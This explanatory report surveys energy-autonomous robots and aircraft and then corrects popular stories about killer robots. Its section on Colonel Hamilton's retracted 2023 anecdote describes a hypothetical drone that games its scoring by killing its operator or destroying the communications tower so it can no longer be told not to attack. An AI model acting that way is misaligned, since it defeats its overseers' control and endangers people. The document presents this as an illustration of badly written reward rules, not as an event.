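The solar-powered aircraft Zephyr's longest flight lasted 67 nights. It began in Kenya, near the equator, where days and nights are about equally long all year. Earlier versions had stayed up for 26 days in 2018 and 64 days in 2022. The longest flight is strong evidence that Zephyr collected as much energy as it used, because no battery light enough for such an aircraft could have made up for a shortfall for that long.

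Zephyr also broke an endurance record set in 1958 and 1959, when two men kept a small Cessna over the Nevada desert for almost 65 days by hoisting up fuel from a moving truck. Zephyr flew slightly longer without being refuelled.

AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* states that the aircraft "concluded" its flight on 28 April 2025, but the magazine Aerospace America reported that the company had to ditch it in the ocean for reasons it was still investigating. This was the second Zephyr prototype lost within three years. The cause may have been unrelated to energy, but the aircraft had to come down after 67 days, so it cannot yet fly indefinitely.

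AALTO wants Zephyr to fly for 200 days at a time, about three times its record. There is no sign that AALTO has made much progress towards that since 2025. In late October 2026, *Aertec to design 'brain' of solar-powered Zephyr aircraft* (Triguero, 2026) still described the aircraft as capable of flying for 67 days. Zephyr's long flights therefore count as "demonstrated". AALTO had planned to sell services with Zephyr by 2026, but the grade would rise only if it flew regularly for customers.

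Skydweller had much more room for solar cells. Its 72-metre wings carried more than 17,000 of them, according to Ars Technica's *Solar drone with jumbo jet wingspan broke a flight record* (2026). It was a rebuilt version of Solar Impulse 2, which had carried a pilot across the Atlantic and the Pacific, and it had become a test aircraft for US military missions. *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days* (Werner, 2026) reports that the aircraft flew for 192 hours and 14 minutes before going down in the Gulf of Mexico. A storm ended the flight, though the aircraft nearly reached home.

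ApusNeo, an aircraft with an 18-metre wingspan from the company UAVOS, is at an earlier stage. *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a 29-hour flight over the Spanish island of Fuerteventura, only a little longer than one day and night. When the article appeared in November, the aircraft was flying again and had completed 80 hours towards a target of 100. This second flight is better evidence because the aircraft had to get through several nights in a row.

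There are also signs of practical use. The National's *Abu Dhabi firm breaks own record for longest autonomous flight* (2026) reports that a solar aircraft owned by Mira Aerospace took part in a three-month wildfire campaign. Such a campaign can consist of many separate flights, with people servicing the aircraft in between, so it is better evidence that the aircraft is useful than that it can stay in the air for long periods. Sceye (2026), an American company that builds stratospheric airships, announced in September that one had completed a round trip between the United States and Japan. An airship gets its lift from helium, so, like the small floating drone, it needs energy mainly to steer and hold its position against the wind.

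These aircraft collect sunlight without help, but people still launch them, plan their routes, watch the weather and arrange permission to cross national airspace. Route planning also affects their energy supply on long flights, because flying into bad weather or a dark winter can leave them with too little power.

### Rovers and a helicopter on Mars

NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity worked on Mars for more than 14 years with nobody there to recharge it or clean its panels. It landed in January 2004, and NASA had designed it to last 90 Martian days. Dust gradually covered the panels and reduced their output, but wind sometimes cleaned them, which the designers had not counted on.

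In June 2018 a dust storm spread around Mars and blocked the sunlight that Opportunity ran on. In its last report, the rover's panels were producing only about 22 watt-hours a day, compared with several hundred before the storm. The rover never made contact again. It had passed the energy-balance test for more than 5,000 days before it clearly failed.

Opportunity's survival also depended on people. In winter, its drivers on Earth parked it on slopes that tilted its panels towards the sun. Its twin, Spirit, became stuck in sand in 2009, and its drivers could not tilt it far enough before the next winter. It stopped communicating in March 2010. The rovers converted sunlight into electricity by themselves, but people worked out where they could get enough sunlight. Both also carried small plutonium heaters to keep their electronics warm, so not all of their energy came from the sun.

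NASA's newer rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance, run on plutonium generators, which can supply power for well over a decade regardless of dust or season. The generators are more dependable than Opportunity's solar panels were, but they don't give the rovers energetic autonomy.

The small helicopter Ingenuity, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, had its own solar panel. Between April 2021 and January 2024 it made 72 flights totalling just under 129 minutes, or roughly eight seconds a day. Limited energy was one reason it flew so little, because much of its electricity went on heating it through the Martian night. Another was that the team on Earth had to plan each flight. Damage to the rotor blades ended the mission, but the power system still worked.

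### Robots that go back to a charger

The most common self-charging robots work indoors. Amazon reported in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses, and its mobile machines drive themselves to their chargers. This is routine, so recharging without human help is clearly "deployed". But the robots do very little to find energy, because people installed the chargers and mapped the building.

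Recharging is harder for a drone because it must land precisely outdoors. Brommer, Malyuta and colleagues (2018), in *Long-Duration Autonomy for Small Rotorcraft UAS including Recharging*, built a system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that does this. Satellite navigation brings the drone back to the area where it took off, but it can be wrong by several metres, and the charging pad is only 90 centimetres wide. The drone therefore uses its camera on the final approach to find printed markers beside the pad. In outdoor tests, most landings came within about 40 centimetres of the target. The drone's legs then touched metal contacts, and charging began.

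The longest experiment lasted 11 hours and included 16 flights, but it took place indoors, where a camera system in the room tracked the drone's position. A second indoor test included 48 flights in 10.6 hours. Outdoors, in light wind, the drone made 24 flights in four hours, or one every ten minutes including charging. A person had to plug in the charging pad, place the drone on it, enter the route and press start. After that, the drone needed no help unless something went wrong. If the battery ran critically low away from the pad, the software would land the drone wherever it was, and someone would probably have to fetch it.

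Companies now sell docks like this in weatherproof boxes, and some American police forces use them to launch drones in response to emergency calls. The start-up Voltair wants to install docks across the power grid. Its investor, Y Combinator (2026), first described Voltair's drones as charging on power lines. A later description mentions charging pads on utility poles, so these are docked drones rather than successors to the Danish design.

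Voltair says each pad adds 1,000 square miles of coverage and that its drones "can remain deployed indefinitely". A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 miles, so a drone would have to fly up to 18 miles out and then return or reach another pad. The company also wants to inspect lines after storms and power cuts, when a pad fed by the same grid might have no electricity unless it had its own battery.

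Swapping batteries avoids the wait for charging. Brommer and colleagues decided against it because a swapping station needs complicated machinery and a stock of charged batteries, whereas a charging pad has fewer parts that can fail. However, *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025), a paper on using drones to keep deer off farmland, cites an earlier system that kept a mission going for three hours with 100 battery swaps. That averages one swap every 108 seconds, so several drones were presumably sharing the station.

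Swapping batteries shortens a robot's downtime but doesn't reduce the energy it needs. The Danish drone flies for 7.5 minutes on a charge, and recharging takes about 100 minutes at 50 watts. To keep the drone in the air almost continuously, a station would need about 15 batteries, with one in the drone and 14 charging. Together the chargers would have to supply about 700 watts, slightly more than the drone uses in flight.

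Humanoid robots have started to swap their own batteries. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video in which its Walker S2 removed a drained battery from its own back and fitted a charged one in about three minutes. The robot has two batteries, so it can stay switched on during the swap. If one charge lasted two hours, a three-minute swap would let the robot work almost 98 percent of the time. UBTech says the robot can work around the clock, but the company's video shows only one swap, so the claim is unconfirmed. People also have to build the charging station, connect it to the electricity supply and replace worn-out batteries.

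## Can a robot live on plants or other organic matter?

A robot that runs on plants has to forage for its fuel, unlike one powered by sunlight or waves. A small American company planned a military robot called EATR that would burn vegetation in a steam engine. Researchers in Bristol, England, built small robots that run on electricity from bacteria. Neither effort led to a robot in regular use.

### A robot with a furnace

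Robert Finkelstein's company, Robotic Technology Inc., came up with the idea for the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) in 2003. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later backed it as an $850,000 small-business project, according to Biodiesel Magazine. The company's project overview, *EATR*, describes a robotic Humvee with sensors, a furnace, an engine, a battery and an arm that could hold a circular saw. It proposes missions such as reconnaissance in the mountains of Afghanistan.

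The engine came from Cyclone Power Technologies, a Florida firm. Heat from burning plants would turn water into steam, which would push pistons and then condense back into water. Because the fire is outside the cylinders, such an engine can run on almost anything that burns.

The 2009 version of the company's briefing estimated that 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation would yield one kilowatt-hour, enough for 2 to 8 miles of driving. It also estimated that about 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms, would take the robot 100 miles. A revised briefing, Finkelstein (2010), in *EATR*, gives the heat content of dry wood, grass or leaves as about 2 kilowatt-hours per pound. Three pounds therefore hold 6 kilowatt-hours of heat and twelve pounds hold 24, so the assumed efficiency was between:

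1/24 ≈ 4 percent and 1/6 ≈ 17 percent

Those assumptions are modest for a small steam engine, but their combined ranges are so wide that traveling 100 miles could require anywhere from 38 to 600 pounds of plants.

The 2010 revision was more optimistic. It assumed that the robot would turn 25 percent of the heat into electricity, and that it would drive about as efficiently as a vehicle with a petrol engine. It also showed how much the result depends on moisture:

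| State of the plants | Heat per pound | Needed for 100 miles at 12 miles per gallon | Needed for 100 miles at 50 miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 kWh | 150 lb | 36 lb |
| Green | 0.9 kWh | 330 lb | 79 lb |
| Freshly cut | 0.6 kWh | 500 lb | 120 lb |

The mileage columns give the petrol consumption of a comparable vehicle, and a Humvee gets roughly 12 miles per gallon. The well-known figure of 150 pounds applies only to dry plants. A Humvee running on freshly cut grass would need more than three times as much, unless it dried the grass first. Finkelstein suggested drying it in a hopper with heat from the engine's exhaust.

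Gathering plants uses energy too. Finkelstein estimates that a brush mower draws 10 kilowatts, a shredder 1 kilowatt, and the arm, sensors and processors another 0.4 kilowatts. The robot was supposed to take in 150 pounds in about 15 minutes. If all this equipment ran the whole time, the harvest would use 2.85 kilowatt-hours.

The robot would get 75 kilowatt-hours from dry plants at 25 percent efficiency, easily passing the energy-balance test. With freshly cut plants and 4 percent efficiency, it would get less than 4 kilowatt-hours, and harvesting would use up most of that. Both results follow from the company's own figures. Only measurements from a working robot could have shown which was more realistic, and the company doesn't appear to have published any.

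### What the companies built

By July 2009 Cyclone had connected a steam generator to a compact furnace and produced enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine. In March 2010 it delivered a complete generator to the University of Maryland. Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* (2010) carries the press release, which gives the generator's maximum output as 10 kilowatts of electricity. Running at that output with 25 percent efficiency would burn 20 pounds of dry plants an hour, so the robot would have to load a pound every three minutes.

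A laboratory at the university was responsible for building the prototype robot, according to CTSM, the laboratory's parent research centre. Finkelstein's briefing states that at the proof-of-concept stage, the plant-fuelled engine would only charge a battery for the sensors, computers and arm, and would not drive the vehicle. The company's overview made moving the vehicle optional and suggested that the equipment might sit on a trailer.

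The demonstration was due in April 2010, according to Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist*. That month, Cyclone told shareholders in a letter that Robotic Technology "is building the EATR" (reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Cyclone Power Technologies Files Audited Financials; Releases Progress Report to Shareholders*, 2010). In his June briefing, Finkelstein still described the demonstration as yet to come and invited companies to invest.

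Little was heard of the project after that. In its 2011 *Amendment No. 2 to Form 10*, filed with the US financial regulator, Cyclone Power Technologies did not include EATR among its main agreements and acknowledged that its engines had "not yet undergone customer testing". A University of Maryland thesis, *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robots* (2012), was still investigating how a vehicle could recognise and pick up plants two years after the planned demonstration.

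Nobody seems to have officially announced the end of EATR. In 2015 Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* reported that the plans had been scrapped "as far as we know". Robotic Technology Inc.'s web page *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, which has a 2025 copyright date, still lists it as a current project. The page is probably out of date, since it names the same two partners, Elbit and Boeing, as the 2010 briefing.

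The generator existed, but its performance figures come from its maker. The foraging robot falls below the grade "claimed" because the company only described what the robot would do and never announced that it had worked.

### The corpse-eating rumour

On 7 July 2009 Cyclone announced that it had finished the first stage of its engine. The subheading of Popular Science's *Cyclone Biomass Engine Takes Next Step in Powering DARPA's EATR Bot* (2009) described a robot that could feed off "grass, furniture, and dead bodies". Gizmodo's *DARPA Stops Trying Not to Be Terrifying, Funds Chainsaw-Wielding, Flesh-Eating Robot* described a machine that would live off flesh, "both plant and animal". Fox News reported that EATR could extract energy from human bodies.

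The two companies issued a denial, quoted at length in *Don't Worry, the Biomass-Eating Robot Will be Vegetarian*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. "This robot is strictly vegetarian," they wrote, adding that its engine would run on "twigs, grass clippings and wood chips". They also pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime under the Geneva Conventions. Fox News updated its article, and on 21 July Discover magazine corrected its earlier story in Bond (2009), *"Corpse-Eating Robot" Actually a Vegetarian*.

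The rumour came partly from the project's own wording. Robotic Technology's overview described a robot that could find and consume "biomass in the environment" and "other organically-based energy sources". Biomass can include animals, and The Register's *US tactical bot has no taste for humans* acknowledged that many commentators, including one of The Register's own, had taken the phrase to mean anything the robot could grab.

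The published list of fuels was also very broad, including coal, municipal trash, palm oil and chicken fat. The engine could burn these fuels if someone supplied them, and the chicken fat was presumably a processed oil. But a reader could easily mistake the list for things the robot would collect itself. The overview even described a scenario in which EATR comes across a dumpster, learns that such containers hold paper and cardboard, and develops "tactics to exploit them". The 2010 briefing listed leaves instead of paper among its examples of materials to gather, but chicken fat stayed on the engine's fuel list.

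The claim that EATR would eat corpses was false. None of the project's published plans proposed using them, and a body would be a poor fuel because it is mostly water. Still, "strictly vegetarian" described the companies' intention, since nothing in the furnace itself would have restricted it to plants. The robot would have relied on recognition software to select plants, and Finkelstein told Scientific American that month that his company was still developing that software.

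### SlugBot

Several years earlier, robotics researchers in Bristol had openly set out to build a robot that would live on animals. They chose slugs, which are slow, have no hard shell and can number 200 per square metre in a wheat field. According to the UWE Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *SlugBot*, the robot had a 1.5-metre arm on a turntable, so it could search the ground around it without using much energy on driving.

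The robot used a camera on its arm to look for slugs under red light, which makes them appear bright and vegetation dark. Stones appear bright too, so the software measured the shape of each bright patch. It drew a square around the patch, with sides as long as the patch, and calculated how much of the square was bright. For example, a slug 30 millimetres long and 6 wide would fill about a fifth of its square, while a round stone 30 millimetres across would fill almost four-fifths.

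SlugBot was meant to carry the slugs it caught to a stationary tank rather than digest them on board. The slugs would ferment into gas in the tank, and a fuel cell would turn the gas into electricity to recharge the robot. When the project ended in May 2001, the prototype could "almost collect slugs", according to UWE Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *Towards True Robot Autonomy*. It did so in a laboratory with a plastic slug, and it had no navigation system for returning to the tank.

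*The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, a later article in The Engineer, gives a more generous account. In it, the robot caught slugs easily, but its fuel cell could never have produced enough energy to run it, so SlugBot did not run on slugs in this account either.

### Electricity from bacteria

The Bristol researchers next turned to microbial fuel cells, which were small enough to fit on a robot. Each cell has two compartments separated by a membrane. Bacteria in the first compartment break down food, which releases electrons. Many organisms pass electrons from food to oxygen, but this compartment contains no oxygen, so the bacteria pass them to an electrode, either directly or through a chemical carrier such as sulphide.

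The electrons then flow through a wire to a second electrode, and this current can power a device. Hydrogen ions cross the membrane to the same electrode, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen from the air to form water. The cell keeps producing electricity as long as the bacteria have food and stay healthy.

The first Bristol robot with these cells, EcoBot-I, weighed 960 grams and moved towards light. UWE Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *EcoBot I* reports that the robot's bacteria lived on refined sugar. The cells used ferricyanide instead of air to accept electrons, and this chemical gradually runs out. People therefore had to supply both the sugar and the ferricyanide, which the robot could not have found outdoors.

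EcoBot-II ran on dead flies and air. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) report in *Energetically autonomous robots* that its eight cells each produced an average of about 20 microwatts, or 160 altogether. That was far too little to run the motors continuously, so the robot stored the energy in capacitors until it had enough for a short burst of activity. In each burst, it moved towards a lamp, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio.

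In the short trials, the robot moved 2 to 3 centimetres about every 14 minutes, according to Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues in *Artificial symbiosis*. It took about six hours to cover 50 centimetres. The researchers ran down the cells before each trial so that nearly all of the energy came from the flies.

With one fly in each cell, EcoBot-II ran for an average of 11 days and covered about two metres, less than a centimetre an hour. Melhuish and colleagues write that it repeated its cycle about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but they recorded only 150 moves in 264 hours, or about one every hour and three-quarters. The robot must have slowed down considerably after the first few hours.

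The eight flies contained about 700 joules of energy, of which the robot used 9.5 joules, or 1.35 percent. The Danish quadcopter that charges from power lines uses 9.5 joules in about a seventieth of a second. In separate laboratory tests, however, the cells converted on average 16 percent of the energy in flies into electricity over 27 days, which is near the top of the range assumed for EATR in 2009. The cells can therefore be fairly efficient, but they produce electricity very slowly.

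People still did all the foraging. They put a fly into each cell, and the robot couldn't catch food or remove waste. They also moistened the electrodes with artificial seawater once a day for about the first five days and added rainwater to the cells. Ieropoulos and colleagues therefore described the robot as having only "some partial form of energetic autonomy".

### A robot with a gut

EcoBot-III added some of the missing steps. It moved to a dispenser, took in partly processed sewage and water, passed the mixture through its fuel cells and expelled the waste. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) called this the first synthetic gut to handle waste as well as food. EcoBot-III received €320,000 of European Union funding, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

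In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report that the robot ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required a person to step in. This is good evidence that a robot can feed itself from a supply in a known place, much as a robot vacuum cleaner recharges at its dock. But people had prepared the food and filled the dispenser, and the robot did not have to search for it.

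A robot swimming in a polluted pond would hardly need to recognise its fuel, because the fuel would be all around it, but it would still have to find water with enough nutrients. University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water* describes a 2015 project in which a robot opens a soft mouth, rows forward to fill its fuel cell with dirty water, and closes the mouth while bacteria digest the nutrients. Once it has stored enough energy, it rows to a new spot. The stated aim was for such robots to operate indefinitely in remote places.

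Some of the Bristol work has since moved away from robots. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Bristol BioEnergy Centre* reports that researchers charged a mobile phone with fuel cells that ran on urine, and that a spin-out company is developing the technology for sale. Fuel cells in a toilet don't need a robot to find fuel, because people supply it.

### Power or control?

None of these projects put a foraging robot into regular use or demonstrated a robot that found its own fuel outdoors and ran on it.

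| Step | SlugBot | EATR | EcoBot-II | EcoBot-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and recognise fuel | A plastic slug in a laboratory | Planned | No | Went to a dispenser |
| Gather it | Almost | Planned | No | Yes, from the dispenser |
| Convert it | Planned | Generator built | Yes | Yes |
| Remove waste | Not on the robot | No method described | No | Yes |

The main obstacle for robots that run on bacteria is low power. Each of EcoBot-II's cells weighed 78 grams, and a steady supply of one watt would take 50,000 of them, weighing almost four tonnes in total. Ieropoulos and colleagues thought that a different charging pattern could improve performance tenfold and that treated electrodes could nearly triple it. If both gains were possible at once, EcoBot-II would have only about 5 milliwatts.

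Ieropoulos and colleagues suggested that a robot could catch flies with a scented trap, which needs no electricity. But even with an endless supply of flies, EcoBot-II would have moved only a few centimetres at a time, and better control would have done little to change that. Microbial fuel cells are better suited to a sensor that turns on occasionally to send a reading.

A furnace can provide much more power. The maximum output of Cyclone's generator was about 60 million times EcoBot-II's average output. For a robot like EATR, the harder problem is control, including handling the fuel. Finkelstein noted that earlier autonomous vehicles had treated vegetation as an obstacle, whereas EATR would have to identify useful pieces, locate them in three dimensions, cut them up and load them into the furnace.

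Modern object detectors would make recognition easier than it was in 2009. The robot would still need to handle wet grass, tangled branches and stones, keep the fire going and clear the ash. Power could become a problem again if the plants were wet or the engine was inefficient, as the low end of the company's estimates shows.

Running a robot on petrol is also simpler for an army. By Finkelstein's figures, a gallon of petrol holds as much energy as 18 pounds of dry vegetation or 60 pounds of freshly cut plants. A foraging robot would therefore be worth using mainly where nobody could deliver fuel, and it would be hard for anyone to reach it there to clear a jammed shredder.

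## Which well-known stories about robots attacking people are wrong?

EATR became known as a robot that eats corpses, but nobody ever finished building it. Other well-known stories about dangerous robots began with real events, such as nine deaths on a firing range or a speech by an Air Force colonel. Their errors are mostly in how they explain those events.

### The gun that killed nine soldiers

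On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The story soon spread under blunter headlines, including The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) and MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*.

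The defence minister gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The crews were using manual mode, in which they aimed each gun themselves and clamped it in position. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the barrels within preset limits. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, it swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the row of soldiers.

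A board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and a lever that apparently switches it between hand and motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police agreed software was not to blame. The investigators also ruled out human negligence, but Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disagreed. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which prevent a gun from turning outside its permitted arc.

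At first, it was reasonable to ask whether software had caused the accident. Days afterwards, ITWeb reported that the army was investigating a possible software glitch, although the army's spokesman assumed that the problem was mechanical. The gun had a computerised mode, and the inquiry took three months to explain why that mode was irrelevant, by which time some accounts had already described the gun as a "robot".

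The size of the burst is still uncertain. Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives the time as an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this type fires about nine shells a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take roughly two seconds and eight would take just under one. Someone may have matched the shell counts with the wrong times. All of the counts are far below the "hundreds" in the first report, and such a short burst would leave almost no time for an officer to intervene.

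The public has to rely on the minister's summary of the inquiry. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* carries an opposition party's later demand for the full report, which the armed forces considered too sensitive to publish. Even if the full report blamed software, the gun would not have been choosing targets. It hit whoever was in the path of its swing, and no account suggests that its system was searching for people.

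### The robots that "turned" on their own side

A soldier operated SWORDS, a small ground robot with a machine gun, by remote control. The US Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007. The following April, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had rebelled almost at once.

The story that a robot aimed its gun at its own side came from a remark at a robotics conference by Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Popular Mechanics, as quoted in opswarfare (2008), took this to mean that the robot had swung in the wrong direction. Gizmodo then suggested that it had pointed "at friendlies", and The Register wrote that it had apparently tried to aim at its human comrades. In the quoted remark, Fahey did not mention anyone in front of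 the gun, and he confirmed that it had never fired when it wasn't supposed to.

Gizmodo soon published a correction, *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, knew of three movements that nobody had commanded. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. All three happened before the robot passed its safety certification, and the robot could not fire without an order from its operator. Foster-Miller had a commercial interest in defending the robot, but Fahey also confirmed in an email that the robots were still in Iraq.

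The company went too far in calling the whole story "an urban legend". Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that Fahey said the turret had moved by itself and "everybody lost confidence in it". Army leaders kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags, and a Foster-Miller executive complained that they might as well have put the guns on tripods. As quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, Popular Mechanics protested that others had used its story to create "a false online rumor", but noted that the companies still hadn't explained the technical problems.

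Gizmodo's first story also changed the meaning of Fahey's comment about the future. In Magnuson's report, Fahey warned that if something went badly wrong, the Army might be unable to field an armed robot for 10 to 20 years. Gizmodo presented this as a setback that the SWORDS incident might already have caused.

In both the South African and the American case, writers described a malfunction as if the machine had acted on purpose. A machine gun that moves without a command is dangerous enough to keep behind sandbags, but engineers can fix it with a better solder joint. That repair would not help if a weapon's software had followed its instructions correctly and still picked the wrong person.

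### The simulation that nobody ran

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that was learning to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reported it. In the story, a human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and the operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

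The story is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the drone finds ten sites, gets 10 points for each one it destroys, and has an operator who forbids three of the attacks:

| What the drone does | Score with no penalty | Score with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks every site | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks every site | 100 | 100 |

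The drone loses points for killing the operator but not for destroying the tower. Either act would help it only if it may attack whenever it hears no objection. In Hamilton's account, the operator "would say yes" before an attack. If the drone needed that yes, killing the operator or cutting the link would leave it with no points. The programmers would also have had to include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things the drone could destroy.

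On 2 June the Society added a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". According to the correction, the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place.

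The reporters at the conference quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", so they were not at fault. Anyone who checked the story against his published words before 2 June would have found that they matched. It would have been better to ask when the simulation took place, what software it used and who else had seen it. The organisation that denied the story has a reputation to protect, but nobody appears to have produced any of those details since.

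The story sounded more like a real event as people retold it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* describes how a screenshot of the conference report circulated on Twitter. A radio station, 98.7 The River (2023), took the story from a Twitter user and carried a description of it as an "incident". As with EATR, people came to believe that a machine had already done something that existed only on paper.

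Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible", which is reasonable because learning programs do exploit badly written scoring rules. His story illustrates that problem well, but it isn't evidence that a military drone has ever done this.

### Who was steering the ground robot?

In February 2026 a video from Ukraine showed a ground robot shooting a Russian soldier at night. *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Combat Robot Engages and Injures Russian Soldier*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, described the robot's detection and targeting as "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The OECD labels both this description and the summary of the event "AI generated".

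News reports about the video describe a person controlling the robot. *Frontline footage shows Ukrainian robot taking on Russian soldier* (Novruz, 2026) relays an account that a drone overhead appeared to be sending the soldier's location to the robot's operator. The robot fired four shots, and two visibly struck the soldier. Euromaidan Press' *A Ukrainian gun 'bot saw a Russian soldier in the dark* (2026) says such a robot "still requires human operators". Software may have helped steady the gun or follow the soldier, but neither report mentions software choosing the target. The robot's main advantage was a thermal camera that let its operator see in the dark.

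Another Ukrainian robot, the Droid TW 12.7, has caused the same confusion. It had a remote operator when it held a road junction for about six weeks in the summer of 2025, and Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that drones watched the area and sent the operator targeting data. Yet Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this the country's first "fully robotic" defence of a position, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) described the machine as an "autonomous system". A smaller Droid captured three soldiers in January 2026, also "remotely", according to Militarnyi's *UGV Eliminates Russian Infantry During Ambush Near Pokrovsk*.

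In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder (2026) cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". A photograph published with RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) shows a soldier training with one of these robots, holding a remote controller. Taking a position without sending soldiers there matters because fewer of them get killed, but it doesn't show who selects the targets.

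Some ground robots now drive themselves. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* describes a combat mission of nearly 20 kilometres in which autonomous driving reduced the operator's workload. This is evidence of autonomous navigation, but it doesn't show that the robot chose its own targets.

### How one interview became a confirmed death

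In June 2026, news outlets ran headlines that presented Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten Ukrainian quadcopters as established fact. New Scientist published his account on 10 June under a headline saying that autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time, and other outlets then changed the account in several ways.

| Where | What changed |
|---|---|
| An article on the technology site Futurism | Kokhanovskyy's account became "the first confirmed death", and ten drones became one |
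| An entry in the OECD's incident database | The test became the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat |
| A photo caption in an opinion article | A drone maker's statement became an announcement by Ukraine |

In the Futurism article *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins wrote that a piloted drone had confirmed the attack afterwards. That probably explains "confirmed" in the title, though the later flight couldn't show what had killed the soldiers. Wilkins ended more cautiously, with the words "if Kokhanovskyy is to be believed".

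The OECD's database entry, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, is another AI-generated summary. It carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone who sees only the organisation's name could easily mistake it for an independent finding. The caption comes from *Ukraine's Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026), whose opening sentence correctly attributes the claim to a drone developer. The photograph shows a six-bladed bomber, although the test used quadcopters.

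More careful writers treated the claim as unconfirmed. Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) presents it as fact in the headline, but the second sentence begins "If true". Two months later, Small Wars Journal still wrote "if confirmed". Tom's Hardware called the interview "the most compelling evidence yet" of killings by AI, which was a fair opinion but did not confirm that they happened.

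All these articles depend on one man's account, so six of them are no stronger evidence than one. Dozens of stories about Libya in 2021 likewise rested on a few sentences by a UN panel. Separate accounts from six people who took part in the test would be much better evidence, even if fewer people read them.

Calling the Ukrainian test "confirmed" may also make better evidence harder to report later. The test may well have happened as Kokhanovskyy described, but if a log or a second witness emerged, headlines would have no stronger word for it, and readers might mistake the new evidence for old news.

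### Slaughterbots and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, commissioned the short film *Slaughterbots* (November 2017) as a warning. In the film, palm-sized quadcopters with explosive charges hunt down political activists and US lawmakers, according to *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones*. It opens with the head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, demonstrating the quadcopters on stage. Crowder (2017) called the film "hyper-realistic".

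The film drew more than 2.1 million views in a little over a month, and many viewers wondered whether the drones were real. A fact-check, *Slaughterbots Video Shows Future of Autonomous Drone Weaponry*, reported that they were not. The makers had also built a website for StratoEnergetics, though its FAQ said the company was invented. Despite this confusion, there is little evidence that scenes from the film circulated widely as real footage.

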